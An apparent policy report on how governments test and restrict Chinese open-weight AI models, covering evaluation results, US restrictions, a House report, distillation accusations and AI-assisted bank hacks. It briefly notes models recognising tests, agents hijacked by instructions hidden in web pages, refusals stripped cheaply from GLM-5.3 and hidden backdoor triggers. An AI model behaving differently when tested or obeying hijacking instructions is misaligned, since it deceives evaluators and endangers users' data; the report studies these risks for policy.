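More disclosure would help only if the developers' tests were reliable. Clement Neo, founder of Neo Research, told Chow that tests could be misleading because models can recognise them. The problem varies widely between Chinese models. The Next Web gives rates of 39% for GLM-5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 60% for Kimi K2.6. Neo Research attributed V4's low rate to weaker reasoning, so the rate may rise as DeepSeek's models improve.

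### Where Chinese and Western results meet

The closest numerical agreement is on Kimi K3, a competitor's model that Z.ai lists at 32.2% on ExploitBench. UK AISI and CAISI reported 32%. Z.ai may have copied the figure, as with GLM-5.2's score.

Chinese and American agencies also worry about the same attack on AI agents. In March 2026, China's national cybersecurity response team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make OpenClaw, a popular agent program, leak its user's data. CAISI had tested DeepSeek's models for this kind of attack, called agent hijacking, six months earlier. The two governments can share this concern despite their political differences, and a hijacking test built around stolen passwords would need few changes to be useful in both countries.

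Testers of DeepSeek R1 seem to have noticed much the same behaviour and drawn opposite conclusions. Qiu and colleagues saw evidence of censorship in the topics that R1 reasoned about but left out of its answers. CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group reported that 6% of R1's reasoning involved sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of content security risk. If those categories include political topics, the Chinese testers were complaining that R1 hadn't suppressed enough. A developer could satisfy them by training the model to keep such topics out of its reasoning too, but outsiders would then lose one of their best ways of detecting the censorship.

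## Do the assessments decide who may buy and use the models?

The assessments mostly don't decide who may buy and use the models. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app on 30 January 2025, eight months before CAISI published its first evaluation of a Chinese model. Taiwan, Australia, South Korea and several American states and agencies restricted DeepSeek within about two weeks of Italy's block. They acted because of concerns about where users' data went and who had made the product, which a benchmark score doesn't resolve.

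American politicians have since cited test results to argue for wider restrictions, and one procurement agreement gives CAISI a formal role. But the main American proposals would restrict Chinese models regardless of their scores.

### Restrictions that came before the tests

| Who acted | When, in 2025 | What the measure covered | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | Late January | Any use by its personnel | Concerns about the model's origin and use |
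| Italy's data protection authority | 30 January | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data | Privacy law |
| Taiwan | 31 January | Government agencies and critical infrastructure | Data leaking to China |
| Texas, New York and Virginia | 31 January to 11 February | State government devices | Data collection and Chinese state influence |
| Australia | 4 February | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on federal government devices | Security risk |
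| South Korea's privacy regulator | 15 February | New downloads of the app | Privacy law |

The Italian and South Korean regulators were judging DeepSeek's conduct. DeepSeek had told the Italian authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, an answer the authority found wholly inadequate. In South Korea, the app returned to the stores in late April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy; it didn't have to change the model. Neither decision stopped an Italian or Korean company from downloading R1's weights and running them on its own server.

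American lawmakers had the same worry. CyberScoop quotes a 2025 congressional report that calls DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering" on Americans, a claim that testing the weights can't confirm or refute.

The Navy's instruction was closer to a ban based on origin, and no test result would have changed it. Taiwan tested DeepSeek's app only after banning it from government use.

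### What American rules cover now

Federal rules have moved from the app towards anything a Chinese company has made. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to favour American-made AI when they buy. The defence authorisation act that President Trump signed that December went further and required the Pentagon to exclude from its systems AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. The restriction depends on who developed the AI, so hosting the weights on an American server doesn't avoid it. CAISI had published its critical report on DeepSeek eleven weeks before the signing, but members of Congress had been trying to ban DeepSeek from government devices since February, so the report can't have been their original reason.

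Outside the Pentagon there seems to be no general federal ban on Chinese models. Two House committees were still recommending one in November 2026.

The Entity List limits what American firms can supply to a listed company, but it doesn't by itself stop them from using what the company gives away. Z.ai had been on the list for about 18 months when Hugging Face ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to investigate a breach of Hugging Face's systems. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese AI companies (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Designating Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but Kimi K3 would remain on thousands of other people's machines.

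The most direct link between testing and buying is a memorandum between CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government. NIST says the memorandum supports evaluation "at the stage of federal procurement" for USAi, GSA's platform for trying out and adopting AI. But GSA launched USAi in 2025 with models from American companies. CAISI's tests for USAi will probably help agencies choose between American products, while its published reports are about Chinese models that those agencies are unlikely to buy.

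| Measure | Status | Role of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon exclusion of DeepSeek's AI | Law since December 2025 | None needed to exclude a model |
| Z.ai on the Entity List | Since January 2025, still listed in November 2026 | None |
| CAISI's memorandum with GSA | Signed by May 2026 | Supports purchasing decisions |
| Bill promoting American open models | Advanced in Congress, September 2026 | Could supply evidence of risks |
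| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Proposed in 2026 | None, since it concerns distillation |
| Government-wide bar on Chinese models | Recommended, 20 November 2026 | Possibly in deciding waivers |

The bill to promote American models would also publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Publicising the flaws of only one country's models would be awkward for CAISI, which already struggles to persuade foreign readers that it is a neutral tester. *Scaling Securely*, a page from the Washington think tank IAPS, lists the model-theft bill alongside a White House memorandum on distillation. Supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027.

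The courts could also limit what the US government does. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, and that any licensing system should have free-speech protections in case they do. A rule about what the government buys carries much less First Amendment risk than a rule about what anyone can publish or download.

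### The House report

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a 50-page joint report on American companies that use Chinese models. They had opened the inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. Airbnb drew their attention because its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

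The committees looked at where the models came from, how their makers had trained them and how companies obtain them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release. They also asked whether American firms have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. They made five findings:

1. American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
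2. Companies adopt them for cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and American firms help by selling training data.
4. Beijing promotes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them, and developers have begun to charge for what they used to give away.
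5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour.

Only the fifth depends on tests of how the models behave. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an article on a small news site, gives some of the evidence. The committees cite the studies of insecure code under political prompts and the assessments of GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits. They also report that someone could cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for about $4,400. This finding about misuse is serious, but it gives Airbnb no reason to stop using Qwen for customer support, because stopping wouldn't affect what a criminal does with GLM-5.3.

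There is good evidence that Chinese models are widely used. Bot Mutiny reports that they made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That share is probably higher than in the economy as a whole, because OpenRouter attracts people who shop around between models. But OpenRouter's figure leaves out models that companies run privately, and the committees warn that such figures could "drastically understate" the total.

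The committees' 12 recommendations include an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models and other components inside a product. The committees would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver for federal use. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically.

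The last two proposals don't obviously fit together. If the ban applies to every Chinese model, a favorable evaluation can't lift it, except perhaps by helping someone get a waiver. Evaluations would still be useful to private companies, since the committees would let them use Chinese models for most purposes, and to people defending against attackers who use the models.

The chairmen compare Chinese AI models with Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove, and with DJI drones, which police forces and utilities had adopted before Washington restricted new drone models. They argue that AI will be harder to remove because people can rename a model and build it into other products. This is a good reason to expect that models will be hard to trace, but a less convincing reason to expect that they will be hard to remove. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one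 Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. A company under investigation has a reason to play down its dependence, but even six months of work at one company is a much smaller problem than replacing radio equipment on towers across rural America.

### Why companies choose them

The three companies made quite different choices:

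| Company | What it uses | Where, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models | Customer support, on US-based servers |
| Anysphere | A Moonshot base model | The foundation of Composer 2, its own model for Cursor |
| DoorDash | 25 authorised Chinese model families | Various uses, each with at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs |

Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Bot Mutiny, which read roughly the first 20 pages, found no accusation that any of the three had broken the law.

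Hosting Qwen in the United States addresses most of the concern that led to the 2025 bans, because customers' messages don't go to Alibaba. But Airbnb still depends on how the model behaves when a guest tries to manipulate it, and the government evaluators have published no separate test of any Qwen model. DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, while CAISI has published evaluations of models from three. These companies therefore had no government assessment to follow for many of their decisions.

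Companies do their own testing instead. The committees reviewed internal evaluation records, and DoorDash distinguishes between models its engineers have tried and models it has authorised. A company can test for things that CAISI doesn't, such as whether a model gives the right refund or understands a complaint in Portuguese. Company tests probably cover hijacking less well, because testing for it takes specialist skill and a customer-support team has little reason to look for it.

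Price seems to matter most. One American executive told AsiaOne that the choice was between "a handful of cents" per million output tokens and $30 to $50. In its letter to DoorDash, the House Select Committee on China acknowledged competitive capability, lower cost and greater customisation as reasons to use the models (*House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

People also choose models faster than governments can test them. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, switched many daily tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its release because it seemed "snappier". Even the unusually quick assessment by UK AISI and CAISI took a week, and it covered only cyberattacks. Krikorian had previously used GLM-5.2 to manage email and documents. Hijacking results are much more relevant to that use, but CAISI didn't publish them for GLM-5.2 until a month after the model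 came out.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, as saying that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. That is too harsh on Airbnb, which kept its data in the United States, but the models' low cost does give companies a reason not to examine those issues closely.

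Open-weight models also appeal to customers who want more control. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argues that open weights let customers control their data, adapt and evaluate models for their own needs, and avoid depending on one provider. Microsoft has an interest in the argument because it sells the cloud computing on which many customers would run such models, but the benefits are real. For example, Hugging Face's investigators used GLM-5.2 to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending the attack data to anyone else.

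### When customers don't know which model they are using

Anysphere sold Composer 2 as its own model. The public learned that it was built on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified the base. Until then, customers had no way of knowing that Composer 2 was based on a Chinese model, which some might have wanted to avoid, or that CAISI's results for Moonshot were relevant to it.

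A bill of materials would fix this cheaply. It would also help with security problems in American models, since customers could check whether a newly discovered weakness affects any product they have bought.

But a customer who knows the base model still doesn't know how the finished product behaves. Anysphere trained its model further, and further training can strengthen or weaken refusals, change political answers and affect resistance to hijacking. A buyer could use CAISI's results for a base model to decide what to test for first, but would then have to test the product itself. Whoever writes a ban on Chinese models also has to decide how much retraining turns a Chinese model into an American one. A ban that applies despite any amount of retraining covers a great many products that don't mention China, while companies can escape a looser ban by retraining a model slightly and renaming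 it.

### Distillation as a reason for restrictions

In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI gave a reason to act against Chinese developers regardless of how well their models behave. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

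American AI companies block users in China. According to the agencies, the Chinese developers got around this through resellers called "transfer stations", which pass requests on and hide who sent them. The developers also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them between teams. They then trained their own models on the American models' answers. The agencies say, for example, that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

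The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the secrecy, the scale and the breach of the American companies' terms. Testing Kimi K3 can't settle that complaint. Similar answers from two models might suggest that one learned from the other, but they could also come from shared training data, and they can't show how a developer got access to the other model. The best evidence would be account and payment records, which the American companies and the agencies hold.

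At least one of the published details conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may be using "R1" and "V3" loosely for later versions, or may have the dates wrong. The discrepancy doesn't refute the broader accusation, but a foreign government asked to act on it could reasonably request a corrected timeline.

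It is also unclear how much of the Chinese models' performance comes from distillation. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that Kimi K3's performance couldn't "be explained away by distillation", according to Uren. Ball's doubt is somewhat credible because OpenAI is one of the alleged victims and would gain from blaming distillation.

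The advisory addresses its recommendations to American AI companies and doesn't tell Americans to stop using Chinese models. It says the companies should detect suspicious accounts, share information about them and "subtly alter" the answers those accounts receive. Altering answers could mislead independent evaluators, because a new account that rapidly sends thousands of difficult questions looks much like a distiller's. A university in Jakarta that compares GPT with GLM this way might unknowingly get deliberately worsened answers from GPT and publish too small a gap between the two models. American companies could avoid this by registering evaluators, but evaluators would then need the companies' permission to test.

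If the US government does punish the developers, the effect on American users will depend on the punishment. A ban on paying the six companies would barely affect Airbnb or DoorDash, since neither had paid them. To stop Americans from using the free weights, the government would have to restrict use itself, and enforcing that rule would require knowing who has a copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

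### The South Korean bank breaches

The House committees present a series of attacks on South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026 as an "early warning". The attacks did considerable damage, but other sources make it less clear what lesson to draw from them.

Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the attacks affected at least 68,000 people across at least seven financial institutions. Shinhan initially reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin 119 and Hana 89, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

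*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes infrastructure that CrowdStrike found associated with the campaign. The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool in which AI agents probe systems for weaknesses, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as its main model. This matches the House account. CrowdStrike also found that the attacker had used American products, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacker used xAI's Grok 4.6, as well as GLM-5.3, through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

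CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, and hasn't linked the attacks to any known group. In early October, police were still considering whether the attacker was an individual or an organised group.

According to CrowdStrike findings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. If so, the attacker didn't need to download the weights or own powerful hardware. Publishing the weights may still have mattered, because it lets anyone host the model, but the case isn't a clear example of a criminal running an open model privately.

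None of these accounts cites a bank's own use of a Chinese model as a cause. A rule against buying such models wouldn't have protected the banks. Better basic security might have, and the chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". The government is now considering loosening the rules that separate banks' networks from the internet, so that banks can use outside AI services for defence. Cyber tests such as those on GLM-5.3 are useful for this kind of decision because they show defenders what attackers can do, but they are much less useful for deciding which chatbot a bank should buy.

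### China may restrict access too

A buyer that chooses a Chinese model must also consider whether the next version will be available. The House committees say new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. China's October 2026 proposal for export controls on AI makes that possibility more concrete, although DeepSeek and MiniMax quickly registered to keep releasing models openly.

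Chinese companies have had good reasons to keep their models open. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in November 2025 that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models", Uren reports. The phrase "right now" suggests that the openness might not last. Once customers have built products on a model, its developer has less need to attract them and can more easily charge them. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes a strategy of giving away the weights, selling services around them and profiting from the dependence that follows, and compares it with Huawei's strategy in telecoms. The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" in similar terms.

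Beijing also has a safety reason to restrict exports, since criminals can use a powerful open model against Chinese targets as easily as foreign ones. Washington has its own motives for restricting such models, and Uren suspects that frequent releases of highly capable open models are coming to an end.

A copy that someone has already downloaded will keep working, and a new licence for the next version doesn't normally change the terms of the old one. A small hospital could keep using its existing model for years. A company that needs the best programming model every few months depends more on the developer's later decisions, and one that buys access through the developer's own service depends on them most. American companies also choose which countries they serve, so a government that replaces Kimi with a closed American model would still depend on a foreign supplier, and it couldn't download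 the model.

### Banning by origin or testing every model

A government can restrict models because of where they come from, or it can set security requirements that every model must meet. The main reasons for restriction need very different evidence:

| Reason for restriction | Evidence that would settle it | Can a test of the weights help? |
|---|---|---|
| The app sends data to China | Contracts, law, network traffic | No |
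| The developer may have hidden a backdoor | Training records, inspection of the model | Only a little |
| Strangers can hijack the agent | Repeated attacks on it | Yes |
| The developer copied American models | Account and payment records | Hardly |
| Customers may become dependent | Licences, cost of switching | No |
| Criminals may use the model | Cyber tests | Yes, but a purchasing ban won't stop them |

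The best argument for banning models by origin is that tests can't rule out a rare hidden trigger. If a military agency can't inspect the training or take the developer to court, a clean test record gives it little protection against deliberate sabotage. A ban is also easier to run, because officials need to know only who made the model and don't have to repeat the tests for each new version. The case for a ban is strong for weapons systems and power grid controls, where a single hidden failure could be disastrous.

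The case for banning Chinese models is much weaker for ordinary uses. A ban would cover both DeepSeek's R1-0528, which was easy to hijack, and GLM-5.2, which resisted every public attack that CAISI tried. It would also allow an American model that was as easy to hijack as R1-0528. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems aren't inherently less secure, and that rules penalising open models as a class would leave other countries to lead in them.

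Outside the United States and China, a ban can also leave a country with few alternatives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that many other countries can't train advanced models but can download and adapt smaller ones. If governments restrict access without offering an alternative, users may turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services or unsupervised providers.

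This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Gomes points to smuggling of restricted chips and to a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Neither shows what happens when a government bans a model that anyone can download. Gomes would instead put safeguards into the chips that could verify what people run on them. These safeguards would take years to reach existing machines, and Brazil would have to trust the foreign companies that make the chips.

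Common standards avoid these problems but require much more of the tests. First, a standard needs a pass mark that gives buyers an absolute limit, for example that no more than 1% of attempts to hijack an agent succeed. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions can't serve as a pass mark, because it depends on how the American models did.

It then needs enough trials to show that a model meets the limit. By the same 3/n rule that applies to backdoor tests, showing a success rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes

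n ≈ 3 / 0.01 = 300 attempts without a single success

Three hundred attempts is ten times the number of requests in CAISI's refusal test. Most evaluators could run that many, but the attempts have to vary, since repeating one weak attack proves very little. Testers would also have to keep inventing attacks, because developers would train their models to resist the old ones.

Lastly, the tester has to test the product the buyer will use, such as Airbnb's customised Qwen with Airbnb's own filters and permissions, or Composer 2 for a Cursor customer. The company that runs the product is usually best placed to do this, with an outside body checking a sample.

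A sensible policy would consider a model's origin only where origin is the source of the risk. Privacy regulators don't need to test a model to restrict an app that sends personal data to China. Armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure can exclude developers they have no legal power over, which for the Brazilian army might include American companies. For customer-support assistants and programming tools, every supplier should have to pass the same hijacking tests and disclose the base model. The House committees propose parts of this policy, limiting the bar in private industry to high-risk functions and asking for a bill of materials. But they ask for systematic evaluation of Chinese models only, although an agent built on an American model can also forward a user's passwords to a stranger.

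## Could one country accept another country's assessment?

No government appears to have agreed to accept another's assessment of an AI model without repeating the tests. Such agreements, known as mutual recognition agreements, are common in other fields and spare manufacturers from paying for the same test in every country. AI models are harder to cover because developers replace them every few months and testers are still working out how to measure them.

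An agreement could cover measurements and leave the conclusions to each government. Indonesia could accept CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to develop exploits and still see no reason to restrict the model. Such an agreement may be possible even between countries that disagree about which results are acceptable. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compared the rules in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, and found no common standard for deciding when a developer can safely publish an advanced model's weights.

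### What acceptance requires

Both governments have to know that they are talking about the same model, and they can check this easily by comparing cryptographic hashes of its files. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one digit of one weight gives a completely different string, and nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Hugging Face lists these hashes for large files, so an evaluator can identify a trillion-weight model in a few lines of text. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report names Hugging Face as the source of the weights but gives no hash. A copy converted from FP16 to FP8 also has a different hash from the original, even if it gives nearly the same answers, so the tester has to list the files it actually ran.

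Matching hashes prove only that the files are the same, not that the model is safe. Tying a result to specific files also limits how long it is useful, because developers release new versions. CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, and by the end of August Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3. The GLM-5.2 results do not automatically apply to the newer model.

The testers also need the same configuration. CAISI documents its own fairly well, giving the numerical precision, chips, agent software and token budgets. But it doesn't name the software that served the model, and it describes several other settings only as "developer-recommended", so a reader has to look them up on a page that Z.ai can change.

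An agreed protocol covers what the configuration leaves out, such as the tasks, the number of attempts, the grading and the treatment of failed runs. Failed runs were why Japan's institute at first ranked GLM-5.3 below its predecessor. That ranking was an honest mistake, and a country that accepted the first Japanese result would have adopted it too.

Because of mistakes like this, a tester's competence needs to be checked separately from its honesty. Other fields do this with proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and compares their results with the known answer. For AI, the organiser could give each institute a model with a planted backdoor, or a copy with a fault in its setup, and see which institutes notice.

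A conflict of interest doesn't have to disqualify a tester, but the tester's report should disclose it. CAISI's background section on Z.ai covers the company's founding, stock market listing, revenue and rise in market value from $7 billion to $65 billion. It doesn't mention that Z.ai is on the Entity List of the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of.

The report also doesn't describe any way for Z.ai or a foreign government to dispute a result. In a simple procedure, both sides would receive the full run records for the disputed tasks, and a laboratory acceptable to both would repeat the tasks.

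### A ministry and the GLM-5.2 report

Suppose a ministry in Jakarta wants to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers as an agent that sorts letters and emails from hospitals. The ministry has CAISI's report and has to decide how much of it to believe.

It can start with the public benchmarks. Two honest testers won't get identical scores, so the ministry needs to know how large a difference is suspicious. If the two scores have standard errors s₁ and s₂, chance alone should keep them within

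1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²)

of each other about 95% of the time. If the ministry's standard errors match CAISI's, this comes to about 2.8 times the published figure:

| Public test | CAISI's score for GLM-5.2, in per cent | Difference that needs explaining, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 9 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 6 |
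| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 8 |
| ExploitBench (attack code) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 2.5 |

One mismatch wouldn't prove much, because with six tests there is about a one in four chance that at least one will exceed its limit by luck. CAISI's own two published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 are 3 points apart. If both had similar standard errors, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, so the two setups probably differed. If the Jakarta team got 24%, it would have no grounds to accuse CAISI of bias.

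The science and maths tests consist of short questions and are cheap to run. The agent tests cost more, but a ministry could still afford them. CAISI limits an agent to 1 million weighted tokens per hacking puzzle and counts each reread token as 2% of a token, so an agent that did almost nothing but reread could use close to 50 million actual tokens. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost $46 per 100 million tokens in its simulated network. At that rate, all 285 hacking puzzles would cost at most about $6,600, and the 489 SWE-bench tasks, which have half the token limit, at most about $5,600. Finding staff who can set up the tests properly is probably harder than finding the money.

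The ministry can't rerun the private tests, including the one on agent hijacking, which matters most for its purpose. But CAISI describes that test's design well enough for someone else to build a similar one. If the new test uses 12 combinations of attacker task and hiding place, as CAISI's does, trying each of the 31 public attacks once on each combination takes 372 practice runs. Running the best attack for each combination in, say, 25 new scenarios takes another 300. If none of the 300 succeeds, the average success rate is probably below 1%. With only 25 runs for each combination, the rate for any one of them is probably below 11%.

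This would also show the ministry whether GLM-5.2 resists malicious instructions written in Indonesian, which CAISI's report doesn't cover. The ministry still couldn't repeat CAISI's tailored attacks, because CAISI developed them with an internal automated system, and it couldn't check the scores of American models tested without their filters. Those scores hardly matter for this decision, since the ministry isn't trying to work out how many months China is behind.

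The ministry could reasonably accept CAISI's capability scores after checking two or three of them. CAISI's hijacking result is a good reason to shortlist GLM-5.2, but the ministry should run its own hijacking test before it lets the agent read real letters.

### Open models, closed models and the countries in between

The ministry has no such option for the leading American models. A government needs Anthropic's agreement to test Mythos Preview with its outer filters off, as CAISI did. Without that agreement, it can test only the models on sale, whose filters may block the test.

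Some governments can get better access than others. The United States and Britain have voluntary agreements with the main American developers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, which is easier for a government with a large market. China is in the weakest position, because American AI companies block users there. A Chinese state laboratory couldn't openly buy even the filtered version of GPT-5.5 to check CAISI's score for it.

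Developers have a reason to keep their weights private, because they can then choose who tests their models and often keep the results confidential. Once a company publishes its weights, anyone can test them, including hostile testers. Chinese models therefore receive more published criticism partly because their weights are open. American open-weight models such as gpt-oss and Amazon's Ergo are similarly exposed, since China or Indonesia can test them as freely as the United States can test GLM.

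Countries that depend on foreign models find a model more appealing if they can check it. Gomes argues that cheap online access to a closed model is no substitute for open weights, because it makes the country dependent on the platform and sends its data abroad. A country that chooses an open Chinese model still isn't fully independent, because it can't train the next version.

A country that is free to check another country's assessment may still lack the chips to do so. Gomes cites a count of public cloud regions with the chips AI needs: 49 in the United States and China, and 52 in the rest of the world combined. To verify an American report on a Chinese model, a country with no such chips would have to rent them abroad, quite possibly from an American or Chinese company.

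A country doesn't have to side with China or the United States on everything, and a small one with good testers can use models from both without fully trusting either. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a version of SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen, while its AI safety institute tests models jointly with its counterparts in Britain, Japan and other American allies.

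### The International Network

The group through which Singapore does this testing is the closest thing to a forum for mutual recognition. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China, Brazil, India and Indonesia were not founding members, so several of the countries most likely to be choosing between American and Chinese models had no part in designing its tests.

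The network's first joint exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. The institutes tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it made up facts that weren't in a text it had been given. They found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results. These were friendly institutes testing the same model, so the differences couldn't be blamed on politics.

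In a later exercise, the members tested one Mistral model and one Google model in ten languages, including Malay, Swahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The testers also found that they couldn't rely on an AI model's grading of the answers unless people checked it. CAISI uses model graders for its refusal tests, so a foreign government should want to see a sample of the graded answers before accepting a refusal rate.

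A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cyberattacks. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because a run can fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a broken tool. The testers had to read the records of what the agents did, because the final score alone might not show why a run failed.

The network has since published a list of what NIST calls "key practices and open questions" for measurement. The list is a sensible step, but with questions still open, it isn't yet a protocol that two testers could follow and expect to get the same number. NIST is also asking for public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating "uplift", which is how much an AI system helps a person do something harmful. Foreign governments that want a say in how American evaluators measure uplift could comment.

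UK AISI and CAISI went further than exchanging methods when they assessed Kimi K3, publishing one set of findings under both names. In 2024 they had jointly tested American models before release. They agreed that K3 was well behind the best American models in cyber, which is useful evidence that neither body invented the gap. But the UK and the US are close allies that share intelligence and have much the same view of China. A joint report also gives readers only one set of results. Two separate tests, published side by side, would have shown how far two competent institutes differ, which a third country needs to know before relying on either.

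### Security certificates and the Huawei centre

Governments have tried before to share judgements about the security of technology. The most successful scheme is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which about 30 countries, including the United States, Japan, India and Turkey, recognise each other's security certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory tests the product against a written standard, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The national bodies also inspect one another periodically, so each has some direct evidence that the others are competent.

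The members originally recognised certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of scrutiny. In 2014 they cut this to the second level, except for products tested against detailed requirements they had written together. Deep inspections depend heavily on the inspector's judgement, so two laboratories may do them differently. The equivalent for AI would be to recognise results from a precisely specified hijacking test long before trying to recognise a general finding that a model is safe.

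A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration and can remain valid for five years. The one-version limit already causes problems for firewalls, because a security update produces a new, uncertified version. If a laboratory took a year to certify GLM-5.2, most users would have switched to other models long before it finished.

China is also outside the arrangement, although it has adopted the Common Criteria text as a national standard. A shared standard evidently isn't enough to make rivals accept each other's results. Membership doesn't oblige a government to buy certified products either. Britain, a member, banned Huawei's 5G equipment even though several Huawei products held Common Criteria certificates at the time.

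Britain had by then inspected Huawei more closely than any certificate requires. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010. Huawei owned and paid for it, but its staff were British and had security clearance. From 2014, a board led by British officials oversaw its work. The staff could read the source code of equipment that British phone companies used.

In its 2019 report, the board described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. One product contained 70 full copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions, some out of date and vulnerable. The board could give only "limited assurance" that officials could manage the risk, and it saw no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre didn't believe the defects came from Chinese state interference.

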